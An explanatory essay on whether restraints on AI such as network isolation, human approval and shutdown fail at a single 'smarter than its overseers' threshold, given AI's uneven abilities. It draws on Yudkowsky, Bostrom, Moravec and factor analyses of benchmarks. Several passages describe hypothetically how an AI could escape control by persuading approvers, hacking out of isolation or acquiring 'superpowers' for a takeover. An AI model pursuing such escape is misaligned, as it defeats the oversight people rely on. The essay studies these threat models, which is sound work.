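# Uneven AI Abilities and the Idea of a Single Superhuman Threshold

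## What is the capability gap, and why does it matter for restraining AI?

In AI safety, the capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and its overseers, either on one skill or overall. The overseers are the people who watch, limit or can stop the system, along with their tools and any AI help they have. A restraint is any limit on the system that does not depend on the system having good goals. Examples include running it on a computer with no network connection, monitoring what it does, requiring a person to approve its important actions, and shutting it down. Training the system to be honest is not a restraint, because that works by changing its goals.

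AI systems are far ahead of people at some skills and behind at others. People who argue about advanced AI often say that restraints work until the system is smarter than its overseers, which suggests a single point in AI progress when restraints stop working. Because AI abilities are uneven, it is not obvious that there is such a point, or how anybody would recognise it.

### Goals or restraints

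One side of the dispute holds that safety has to come from the system's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this as early as 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He compared the designer of an AI to a toll bridge engineer who plans for ten times the expected traffic. He wanted designers to stop assuming that somebody could always pull the plug on the first version, and to assume instead that it must contain no error from which they could not recover. This was a rule for planning, but he also thought a very fast rise to superintelligence was the most likely outcome.

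In his later essay *AGI Ruin*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that "anything substantially smarter than you poses a threat". AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He argues that such a system could probably escape even if all it did was produce text for people to read. He also stresses that there may be no second attempt, because although engineers can learn from the failures of weak systems, the first failure of a dangerous one could kill everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added another premise to this side of the argument. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he treated intelligence and final goals as independent, so that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. If he is right, we can't assume that a more intelligent system will be kinder.

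The other side argues that restraints can work for a useful period. On this view, a restraint needs to hold only while AI systems are already good enough to do valuable work, such as research on making their successors safe.

Yudkowsky replies that there is no period when AI is both very useful and still possible to restrain. He points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, but owning one does nothing to stop another company from building something lethal six months later. He thinks any system able to prevent that is too capable to be safe through weakness. The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on whether AI becomes very useful before it becomes good at getting past restraints.

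### Smarter at what, and than whom?

People who call a system "smarter than its overseers" make two choices, usually without stating either. One is which skill to compare. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Its special chips could do nothing except chess. The machine was better at chess than everyone who could have switched it off, but this did not make it harder to switch off, because chess skill does not help a machine resist being unplugged.

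A capability profile avoids the problem by listing a system's level on each of several skills. The choice of skills depends on the profile's purpose. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider lists of mental abilities such as memory, lists of practical skills such as coding, and lists based on what people actually use AI for. If the purpose is to judge whether restraints will hold, the natural entries are persuasion, hacking, concealment and long-range planning.

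Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* includes examples of dangerous systems with different abilities. One can design molecular machinery and has permission to build it. Another can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. A third can handle people as if they were machinery and has a two-way channel of any kind to them. A system could match one of these descriptions and fall well short of the others.

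The other choice is the overseer, who may be one person, a team, or a team with AI tools. Suppose that an AI system hides a flaw in a program, and that one reviewer has an even chance of finding it. Three reviewers who work independently would all miss it one time in eight. Give them a scanning tool that catches four such flaws in five, again independently, and the flaw gets through one time in forty. The AI system is exactly as skilled at the end of this story as at the beginning, yet the gap between it and its overseers has changed a great deal. (Real reviewers share training and blind spots, so they would do worse than the arithmetic suggests.)

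The AI side can grow in the same way. Moravec pointed out that every animal has to learn for itself, whereas what one machine has learned can be copied to any number of others. So comparing one AI system with a whole company of overseers may be as misleading as comparing it with a single tired reviewer.

### Three claims in one phrase

Even for a specific skill and overseer, the idea that restraints fail once AI is smarter than its overseers combines three claims, and a person can accept one and reject another.

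The existence claim is that a system far enough ahead of people in every skill would defeat every restraint. An adult locked in a house by a three-year-old who holds the key, for example, could talk the child into handing it over, find another way out, or wait until the child falls asleep. The choice of method hardly matters, because the adult is better than the child at all of them. The claim includes no date or specific level of ability, so someone who believes it may still expect restraints to work for decades. It is also hard to test, because nobody has a system that far ahead in every skill.

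Restraints on AI may fail at different times because defeating them can take different skills. A system could get past a human approval requirement by persuasion, but defeating isolation from the network may take hacking. If AI gains these two skills years apart, the two restraints should also fail years apart. That would contradict the simultaneity claim, which holds that restraints of different kinds would fail at about the same point in AI progress.

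The predictability claim is that we can use a measure of general ability to predict when restraints will fail. Suppose a company tracks one overall test score and plans to stop relying on human approval when its models reach 80. The plan is sound if all models that score 80 are about equally persuasive. If one is a poor persuader and another can talk most people into most things, the score is useless for this purpose, even if it ranks the models well overall.

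A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Morris and colleagues describe general ability as a floor, and treat a rising floor as an early sign that unusually strong skills may appear above it. Such a sign is a reason to start testing for persuasion or hacking, but no one can use it to predict which skill will improve sharply, or when.

Moravec's image of a rising flood helps to distinguish the claims. He imagined human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Computer performance is water that slowly rises over the landscape. He estimated that it had reached the lowlands around 1950 and the foothills by the late 1990s, and would cover the peaks within another half century. In this picture, the existence claim is true because the water eventually covers everything.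 The predictability claim is also true for anyone with an accurate map of the heights. The simultaneity claim is false, even though the water has a single level, because the lowlands flood about a hundred years before the peaks. So even if AI ability is a single rising quantity, it would pass the human level in all the skills that matter for restraints at about the same time only if those skills lay at about the same height.

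The opposite combination is also possible. In 2001, Yudkowsky recommended that designers assume a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours. In that case, every restraint would fail at practically the same time, but a test score from the month before might have given no warning.

Evidence can therefore favour one claim and count against another. If AI systems passed people at persuasion several years before they passed them at hacking, that would count against the simultaneity claim but would not affect the existence claim. Unevenness is not good news in itself, because a system that is worse than its overseers at nearly everything may still be better at the one skill on which their only means of restraining it depends.

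### How AI ability came to be called "jagged"

Researchers noticed decades ago that machines' abilities are uneven. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. In *The Universal Robot*, he recalled the shock of the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned performed about as well as college freshmen. The best programs for controlling a robot took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often did worse than a six-month-old child.

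The most quoted version of Moravec's paradox comes from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers or take an intelligence test at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent and feels hard because people are not very good at it.

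Moravec's paradox is doubtful as a law. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. Many tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and machines, and many others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. In his account, researchers see a paradox because they find these tasks uninteresting and look only at those that are easy for one and hard for the other. He adds that recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a skill out of reach for machines until their performance improved sharply around 2012.

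A more modest version of the claim survives this criticism. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) states that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly correlated with how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Even this modest version makes AI harder to restrain, because overseers cannot use their own sense of difficulty to judge what a system will be able to do next.

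The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023 through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues described a randomised trial with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers measured how well each consultant worked unaided, then assigned each one to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short lesson in writing prompts.

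One assignment concerned a new product and how to bring it to market, and called for ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Those who scored in the lower half on the initial test gained 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half. The other assignment was a brand strategy case, in which the right answer depended on reading a spreadsheet together with subtle hints in interview notes. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with GPT-4 and the lesson. The model processed the numbers correctly but missed the hints, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

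Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly a "jagged frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on either side of it. The brand case is a single task and GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems. The result about people is more likely to still apply. AI help worsened the judgment of experienced professionals who had an incentive to get the answer right, on a task where they had no obvious sign that the AI would do badly. Giving a team of overseers AI tools therefore doesn't automatically make the team stronger.

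The word then spread well beyond consulting. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave a talk on it in October 2025. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she credits the term to Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consultant study, and much of its popularity to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Her examples include models from 2024 that answered about half the questions on a test of PhD-level science but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

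The word "jagged" gained more than one meaning as it spread. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, applies it to failures within a single skill, as when a model solves a word problem but gets it wrong once an irrelevant detail is added. She notes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Unevenness within a skill affects how reliably a system could carry out an attack on a restraint, while unevenness between skills affects which restraint would fail first.

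Morris and colleagues define jaggedness as the unevenness of a capability profile measured against the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which suits comparisons between skills. The comparison with people is needed because their abilities are uneven too. A system counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, or if it is equally far above people at every skill. A smooth system can therefore be very dangerous, and the existence claim is about a system far ahead of people across the whole profile. The measure is limited for studying restraints because it compares a bare model with people who have no tools, while overseers normally have tools.

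Toner expects jaggedness to last, but she says AI could still eventually become better than people at most things or at everything, and cause a great deal of disruption before then. She wants people to study the order in which abilities arrive and how much time passes between them.

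## Why did many people expect a single superhuman threshold?

The idea of one point at which machines overtake people goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity* but did not expect the machine to be docile. Just as people are not the tools of rabbits,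 he thought, such a machine would not be humanity's tool.

Good knew that abilities were uneven. He wrote in the same paper that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people in imagination. Because his definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires a lead in every activity, it describes an end state and doesn't specify whether the leads arrive together or decades apart. The intelligence explosion requires a lead only in designing machines, so a machine that was very poor at conversation, and therefore not ultraintelligent, could still start it.

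Many later writers nevertheless treated superhuman ability as one level that a system reaches all at once. They did so partly because a formal measure seemed to put every mind on one scale. There were also three arguments that AI would pass people at every skill at about the same time.

### A single scale for every mind

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence for any agent at all, whether animal, person or machine. Informally, they take it to be how well an agent achieves goals across many different environments. To turn this into a number, they have the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back something to observe and a reward between 0 and 1. Almost any task fits this pattern. In a game of guessing how coins will land, for example, the action is the guess, the observation is the result of the toss, and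 the reward is the money won. The agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

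Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is complex enough to carry little weight, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing anywhere else. A crude learner that only records which actions have earned rewards would outrank it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, is at the top of the scale. Nobody can build AIXI, and nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Legg and Hutter offer the measure as a definition, not a practical test. They were unsure how high people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

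For Legg and Hutter, one attraction of the measure is that it allows direct comparison of any two agents. This is also a weakness when judging restraints, because two agents can have the same score but threaten different restraints. Suppose, artificially, that there are only two environments. One tests persuasion and takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8. The other tests hacking and takes 4 bits, so its weight is 1/16. An agent that earns 0.8 at persuasion and nothing at hacking scores 0.1. An agent that earns 0.4 at persuasion and 0.8 at hacking also scores 0.1.

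The weights cause more trouble in realistic cases. Describing a particular company's staff or network would take an enormous number of bits, so success at manipulating the staff or breaking into the network adds almost nothing to the score. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages, but 10 bits are enough to change a weight a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* starts from nearly the same informal definition as Legg and Hutter but concludes that any reduction of general intelligence to one linear quantity is arbitrary.

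The maximum score reflects every skill, because AIXI, which achieves it, eventually performs optimally wherever a general agent could. Below that maximum, many different sets of abilities produce the same score. The formula can therefore rank all agents on one scale, but expecting real systems to surpass people at everything at the same time requires an argument about where skills come from.

### One core behind every skill

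The most direct argument is that skills have little room to be uneven, because a single capacity produces them all:

1. People can do many things that their ancestors never had to do, such as designing rockets, so a general capacity for learning and solving problems must drive most human skills.
2. A capacity of the same kind will drive the skills of advanced AI systems.
3. Anything that improves this capacity improves all the skills that depend on it.

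Conclusion: AI skills will rise together, and will pass the human level at about the same point.

The *general intelligence* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, supports the premise about people by comparing them with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet people are far better at learning new kinds of things. The entry infers that some set of factors in human brains adds up to one central ability to learn.

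Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, take a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online answers to readers' questions. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they imagine two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the trips she has practised, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and even help lay out the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that some kinds of thinking are like Beth's map, useful for many purposes. They recommend judging a system's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows.

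They also say that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could not play checkers, whereas a variant of the algorithm that mastered Go also broke records at chess and excelled at Atari video games. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and they offer no way to measure it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a threshold because they think our ancestors crossed one that the ancestors of chimpanzees did not. In *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they point out that chimpanzees do no science at all, rather than doing it badly, although their brains are quite similar to ours. They also imagine aliens who are about as technologically advanced as us but better at chess and poker and worse at abstract mathematics. They ask how anyone could say whether such aliens were "human-level", and define the level by its result, the ability to build and maintain a technological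 civilisation.

That definition is coherent, but it would not help overseers much. Aliens good at poker might be better at bluffing past a guard than aliens good at mathematics, even though both could build a civilisation.

The contrast with chimpanzees may also have another explanation. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, part of a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant questions whether human power comes from general intelligence, since it may come from better ways of storing and passing on information. Another points out that changes in human intelligence cannot explain the huge growth in what people have been able to do over the last 20,000 years. Someone else replies that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. If culture explains much of human power, the contrast with chimpanzees is weaker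 evidence of how much a single machine would gain from more intelligence.

Even if people have a common core, AI systems may not. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* attributes much of the link between human skills to the similar design of people's brains. Most people can see, remember, use language and handle objects. AI models can have vastly different designs, and a language model may have no long-term memory or way to move objects. Statistics on actual models can show whether their abilities rise together, and the answer need not be the same as for people.

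The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on the common core in a written debate that MIRI published in November 2021. Ngo thought AI systems might do valuable intellectual work, such as scientific research, before they became good at pursuing their own goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky held that the thinking that solves hard scientific problems is the same thinking that finds ways around obstacles, including people who try to restrain the system. Ngo also asked what this theory had correctly predicted in advance. This was a reasonable question, because someone who already believes in a deep common core can fit almost any history of progress to it.

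If the common-core argument succeeded, it would mainly support the predictability claim, because a good measure of the core would show roughly how strong a system was at persuasion, hacking and everything else. The simultaneity claim would also require the skills to lie at about the same height in Moravec's landscape. The argument doesn't establish the existence claim either, because it concerns how skills improve, not whether restraints can withstand them.

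A strong common core would make oversight harder in one respect. If persuasion, hacking and planning all improved together, no system would be dangerous at only one of them, and minor incidents that could have served as warnings would come at about the same time as major ones. People who expect plenty of warning are therefore assuming, knowingly or not, that AI skills will be uneven.

### Building the missing skills

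Bostrom does not need skills to rise together. He accepts that AI systems may have very different profiles, but argues in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* that once a system can improve its own intelligence, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach". A system with poor social skills, for example, could use its skill at AI research to give itself better ones. In outline:

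1. Some AI system will become better than people at AI research, even if it is worse than them at other things.
2. A system that is good enough at AI research can build any intellectual skill it lacks, in itself or in a successor.
3. It can do so faster than people can respond.

Conclusion: soon after AI passes people at AI research, it will pass them at everything else that matters.

Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to a system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* summarises them roughly as follows:

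| Superpower | What an AI system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
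| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for a takeover |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system could overcome most restraints with much less. To get past a human approval requirement, it has to outwit only the few people who give the approval, and it may not need any of the other five skills. Years before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky used persuasion to represent overall superiority in role-played games, where he played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it.

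James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), objects that Bostrom's case depends on switching between three meanings of "intelligence": the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks people can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. A system that beats people at all mental tasks will beat them at AI research. But to conclude that this leads to runaway growth, Fodor argues, Bostrom has to treat intelligence as a single quantity.

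Bostrom's formula for growth shows what Fodor means. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains, Bostrom treats growth in intelligence as "optimization power", meaning effort at improvement, divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard improvement is:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

If the system does its own research, $O$ rises in proportion to its intelligence $I$, so with $R$ constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But a capability profile has no single $I$ to put into the equation. A system might become twice as good at writing efficient software without getting any better at reading people.

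The argument can survive this objection in a modified form. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested considering any self-amplifying ability, where a system with more of it is better at creating systems with more still. If AI research is such an ability and also helps produce other skills, there can be runaway growth even without a general quantity called intelligence. Fodor's objection then applies to the link between research and the other skills. Some of those skills may require experiments on real people or data that nobody has collected yet, and a better researcher can't always get these faster.

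The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any one project could race ahead in this way. Brundage quotes his view that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". (Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated the speed of such a takeoff in blog posts and then in person in 2011.) Brundage also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology is strongly related to how fast it improves.

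Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether the system that does AI research would be the one that gains the skills. A system that helps develop a hacking tool, for example, need not be good at hacking. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes AI research as many separate tasks, which AI can take over one after another without any system rewriting itself. The result would be a large collection of services, each skilled at its own job, that together could do everything people can do. He also distinguishes the ability to learn quickly, for which we call a child intelligent, from competence, for which we call an expert intelligent.

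Drexler's forecast was not entirely accurate, because companies now sell single models that write code, translate and give advice. But his distinction still matters for restraints on AI, because a company's research may produce one highly persuasive system without making all its other systems persuasive.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will eventually far surpass people. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he disputes that an AI's becoming smart enough to improve itself is a crucial threshold. He expects AI systems to do research much as people do and to get gradually better at it. He also sees little reason to expect extremely fast self-improvement before AI makes superhuman contributions to other fields, including safety research.

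Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that gradual improvement can still lead to a sudden change, as it does in nuclear fission. If each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to slightly more than one, the reaction grows. Over a thousand generations, a factor of 0.99 cuts the number of neutrons to less than a ten-thousandth of the original, while a factor of 1.01 multiplies it about 21,000 times. AI research might likewise begin to sustain its own growth after a small improvement. But that could happen well before or well after AI surpasses people at persuasion or hacking, so this threshold doesn't correspond to human-level ability at any particular task.

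If Bostrom's argument were right, it would support the simultaneity claim, because a system would acquire its missing skills within a short period and every kind of restraint would fail in that period. But it would count against the predictability claim as people usually mean it. A system with an unimpressive overall score in March could be superhuman at everything by June, so overseers would do better to measure only its skill at AI research.

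The argument would also explain how a system could get far ahead of people in every skill, as the existence claim describes. It would not show that such a system must win. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticises the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as a person does to a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant and a mouse. That is a good question about taking over the world, but it has less force against the existence claim, because skill plainly helps with tasks like getting past guards and firewalls.

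### A narrow human range

People seem very different from one another in ability, but the differences may be small on a scale that includes animals and possible machines. This suggests an argument about speed:

1. On such a scale, all people lie close together.
2. AI progress does not slow down when it reaches them.

Conclusion: at every skill, AI will go from worse than nearly everyone to better than everyone in a short time.

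Brundage reports that Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, thinks the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. On this view, an AI system that has just reached the village idiot's level is nearly at Einstein's too.

But the width of the human range depends on the scale. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates gradual progress with an invented scale, while warning that IQ does not really work this way. Rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, average people 100 and Einstein 200. The human range is therefore 140 points wide, nearly three times the distance from a rat to the village idiot. An AI system that gained points at a steady rate would spend most of the time between rat and Einstein inside the human range. Nobody can say whether this picture or Bostrom's is closer to the truth, because nobody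 has a usable unit of intelligence for rats, people and machines. The question is easier to answer for a single skill, because we can look up how many years AI took to get from a beginner's level to a champion's.

The premise about steady progress is also uncertain. Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of growing complexity, as human intelligence may too. (Bengio has since warned publicly about catastrophic risks from superhuman AI.) A wall at exactly the human level would be a strange coincidence unless something about people caused it, such as AI's reliance on human writing for training.

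Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. The New Atlantis quotes his claim that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He sees intelligence as a mixture of many types of thinking, each with its own continuum. We cannot rank animals such as a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, as we should be able to if it had only one dimension.

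Kelly is right about the animals, but his conclusion goes too far. If an AI system is better than a person at every type of thinking, it is smarter than that person however we weight the types, even without a single scale. The comparison is unclear only when each is better at something. His objection therefore doesn't refute the existence claim. It is a stronger argument against picturing intelligence as a single line with the human level marked on it. That picture makes the simultaneity and predictability claims tempting.

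The narrow-range argument works without that line if it applies to each skill separately. It would then show that AI passes through the human range quickly at each skill, but not that it does so at every skill at the same time. Suppose that AI takes six months to go from the level of a poor persuader to that of the best, and does the same at hacking in six months, but starts five years later. Two restraints, human approval and isolation from the network, could then fail about five years apart. The simultaneity claim would require support from one of the other arguments. Overseers would still have less time to react. Once a test showed that a system was as persuasive as an average person, they would have less than six months to replace any restraint that depended on people being hard to persuade.

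## Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics, for example, tends to beat them at science questions and coding too. We would see this pattern if one core ability produced every skill, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but also if newer models were better at many unrelated things. The tests also leave out most of the skills an AI system would need to get past a restraint.

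In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, explained this. His work led to factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for the scores on many tests. A general factor is one such quantity that accounts for much of the variation the tests share.

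### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each test. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, filled in such a table for 591 language models and 12 tests. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two tests rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that there is no such trend at all. These are the correlations between four of their tests:

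| | Word problems | Advanced maths | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced maths | 0.80 | | |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | |
| Everyday scenes | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

In the test of everyday scenes, a model reads about a situation, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away, and must choose the most plausible of four continuations.

The simplest explanation of such a table is that every model has some amount of one general ability:

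$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$, in standard deviations above or below the average model. The model's general ability is $g_i$, on the same kind of scale. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly test $j$ depends on $g$. The remainder $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a special talent for that test.

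If the remainders on different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations. Loadings of about 0.83 for word problems, 0.97 for advanced maths and 0.81 for US history reproduce the three correlations between those tests. For example, the correlation between word problems and US history is 0.83 × 0.81, or about 0.67. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test that $g$ explains, which averages about 76% across the three tests.

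No single loading fits the everyday scenes test. Its correlation with advanced maths implies a loading of about 0.63, but its correlation with US history implies one slightly above 1, which is impossible because $g$ would then explain more than 100% of the variation. The history test involves reading difficult passages, so perhaps both it and the everyday scenes test require a skill with English prose that the maths tests hardly use. A second factor could represent that skill.

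Adding a factor always improves the fit a little, so researchers need a rule for when to stop, and a common one is parallel analysis. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which is roughly the number of tests' worth of variation it accounts for. Researchers keep only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from tables of the same size filled with random numbers.

Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model did not fit their data well. They settled on a general factor, which explained 66% of the variation, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variation.

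### One large factor in different samples

Burnell and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed only 29 models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed thousands of models on 19 sets of short puzzles, such as looking things up in a table of penguins and spotting sarcasm. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed much stronger models, using scores published in July 2026.

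| Study | AI models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of common variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 74.5% of common variance |

(Common variance is only the variation that the tests share, so those percentages are not directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's.)

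All four average correlations are higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. This is partly because AI tests can be very long, since models don't tire, and longer tests are less affected by luck. Among Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. That is still high, but their tests were also more alike than those in a good test battery for people. For example, none involved spatial reasoning.

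### Does one number lose anything?

Zhu asked whether tests of economically useful work measure anything beyond general ability. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every model through the same benchmarks, or standard tests. Zhu kept 421 configurations, each a single model at one setting, such as a given amount of reasoning before it answers. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

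Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. They cover professional tasks, jobs done through a computer's command line, banking procedures, and conversations in which the model uses software tools to help a simulated customer. The other eight cover science questions, broad knowledge, physics, coding, long documents and following instructions.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The largest factor had an eigenvalue of 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data could produce. The next factor's eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 for random data, so parallel analysis kept only one factor. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. The 74.5% figure comes from a separate calculation. Zhu extracted three factors anyway for that calculation because a single factor's share would be 100% by definition.

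However, a different rule, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra factors, gave four factors for the same data. Zhu also cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors among 44 benchmarks. The number of abilities attributed to AI therefore depends partly on the choice of method.

Zhu's other test avoids this choice by comparing how well two summaries of a model predict its scores. Zhu hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using only a model's average score and then using three factors. Zhu checked both sets of predictions on models left out of the fitting. The average score alone explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error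 of about 1. The three factors also helped to predict the eight non-work benchmarks, so the information missing from a single number is not only about paid work.

Those results come from linear methods, which multiply each input by a weight and add them up. The result reversed when Zhu used tree methods, which sort models through a series of yes-or-no questions. Three factors then did worse than the average score, and the error rose by about 0.2. I would trust the linear result more, because tree methods predicted less well overall and 96 configurations is little data for them, but the advantage is still small and depends on the method.

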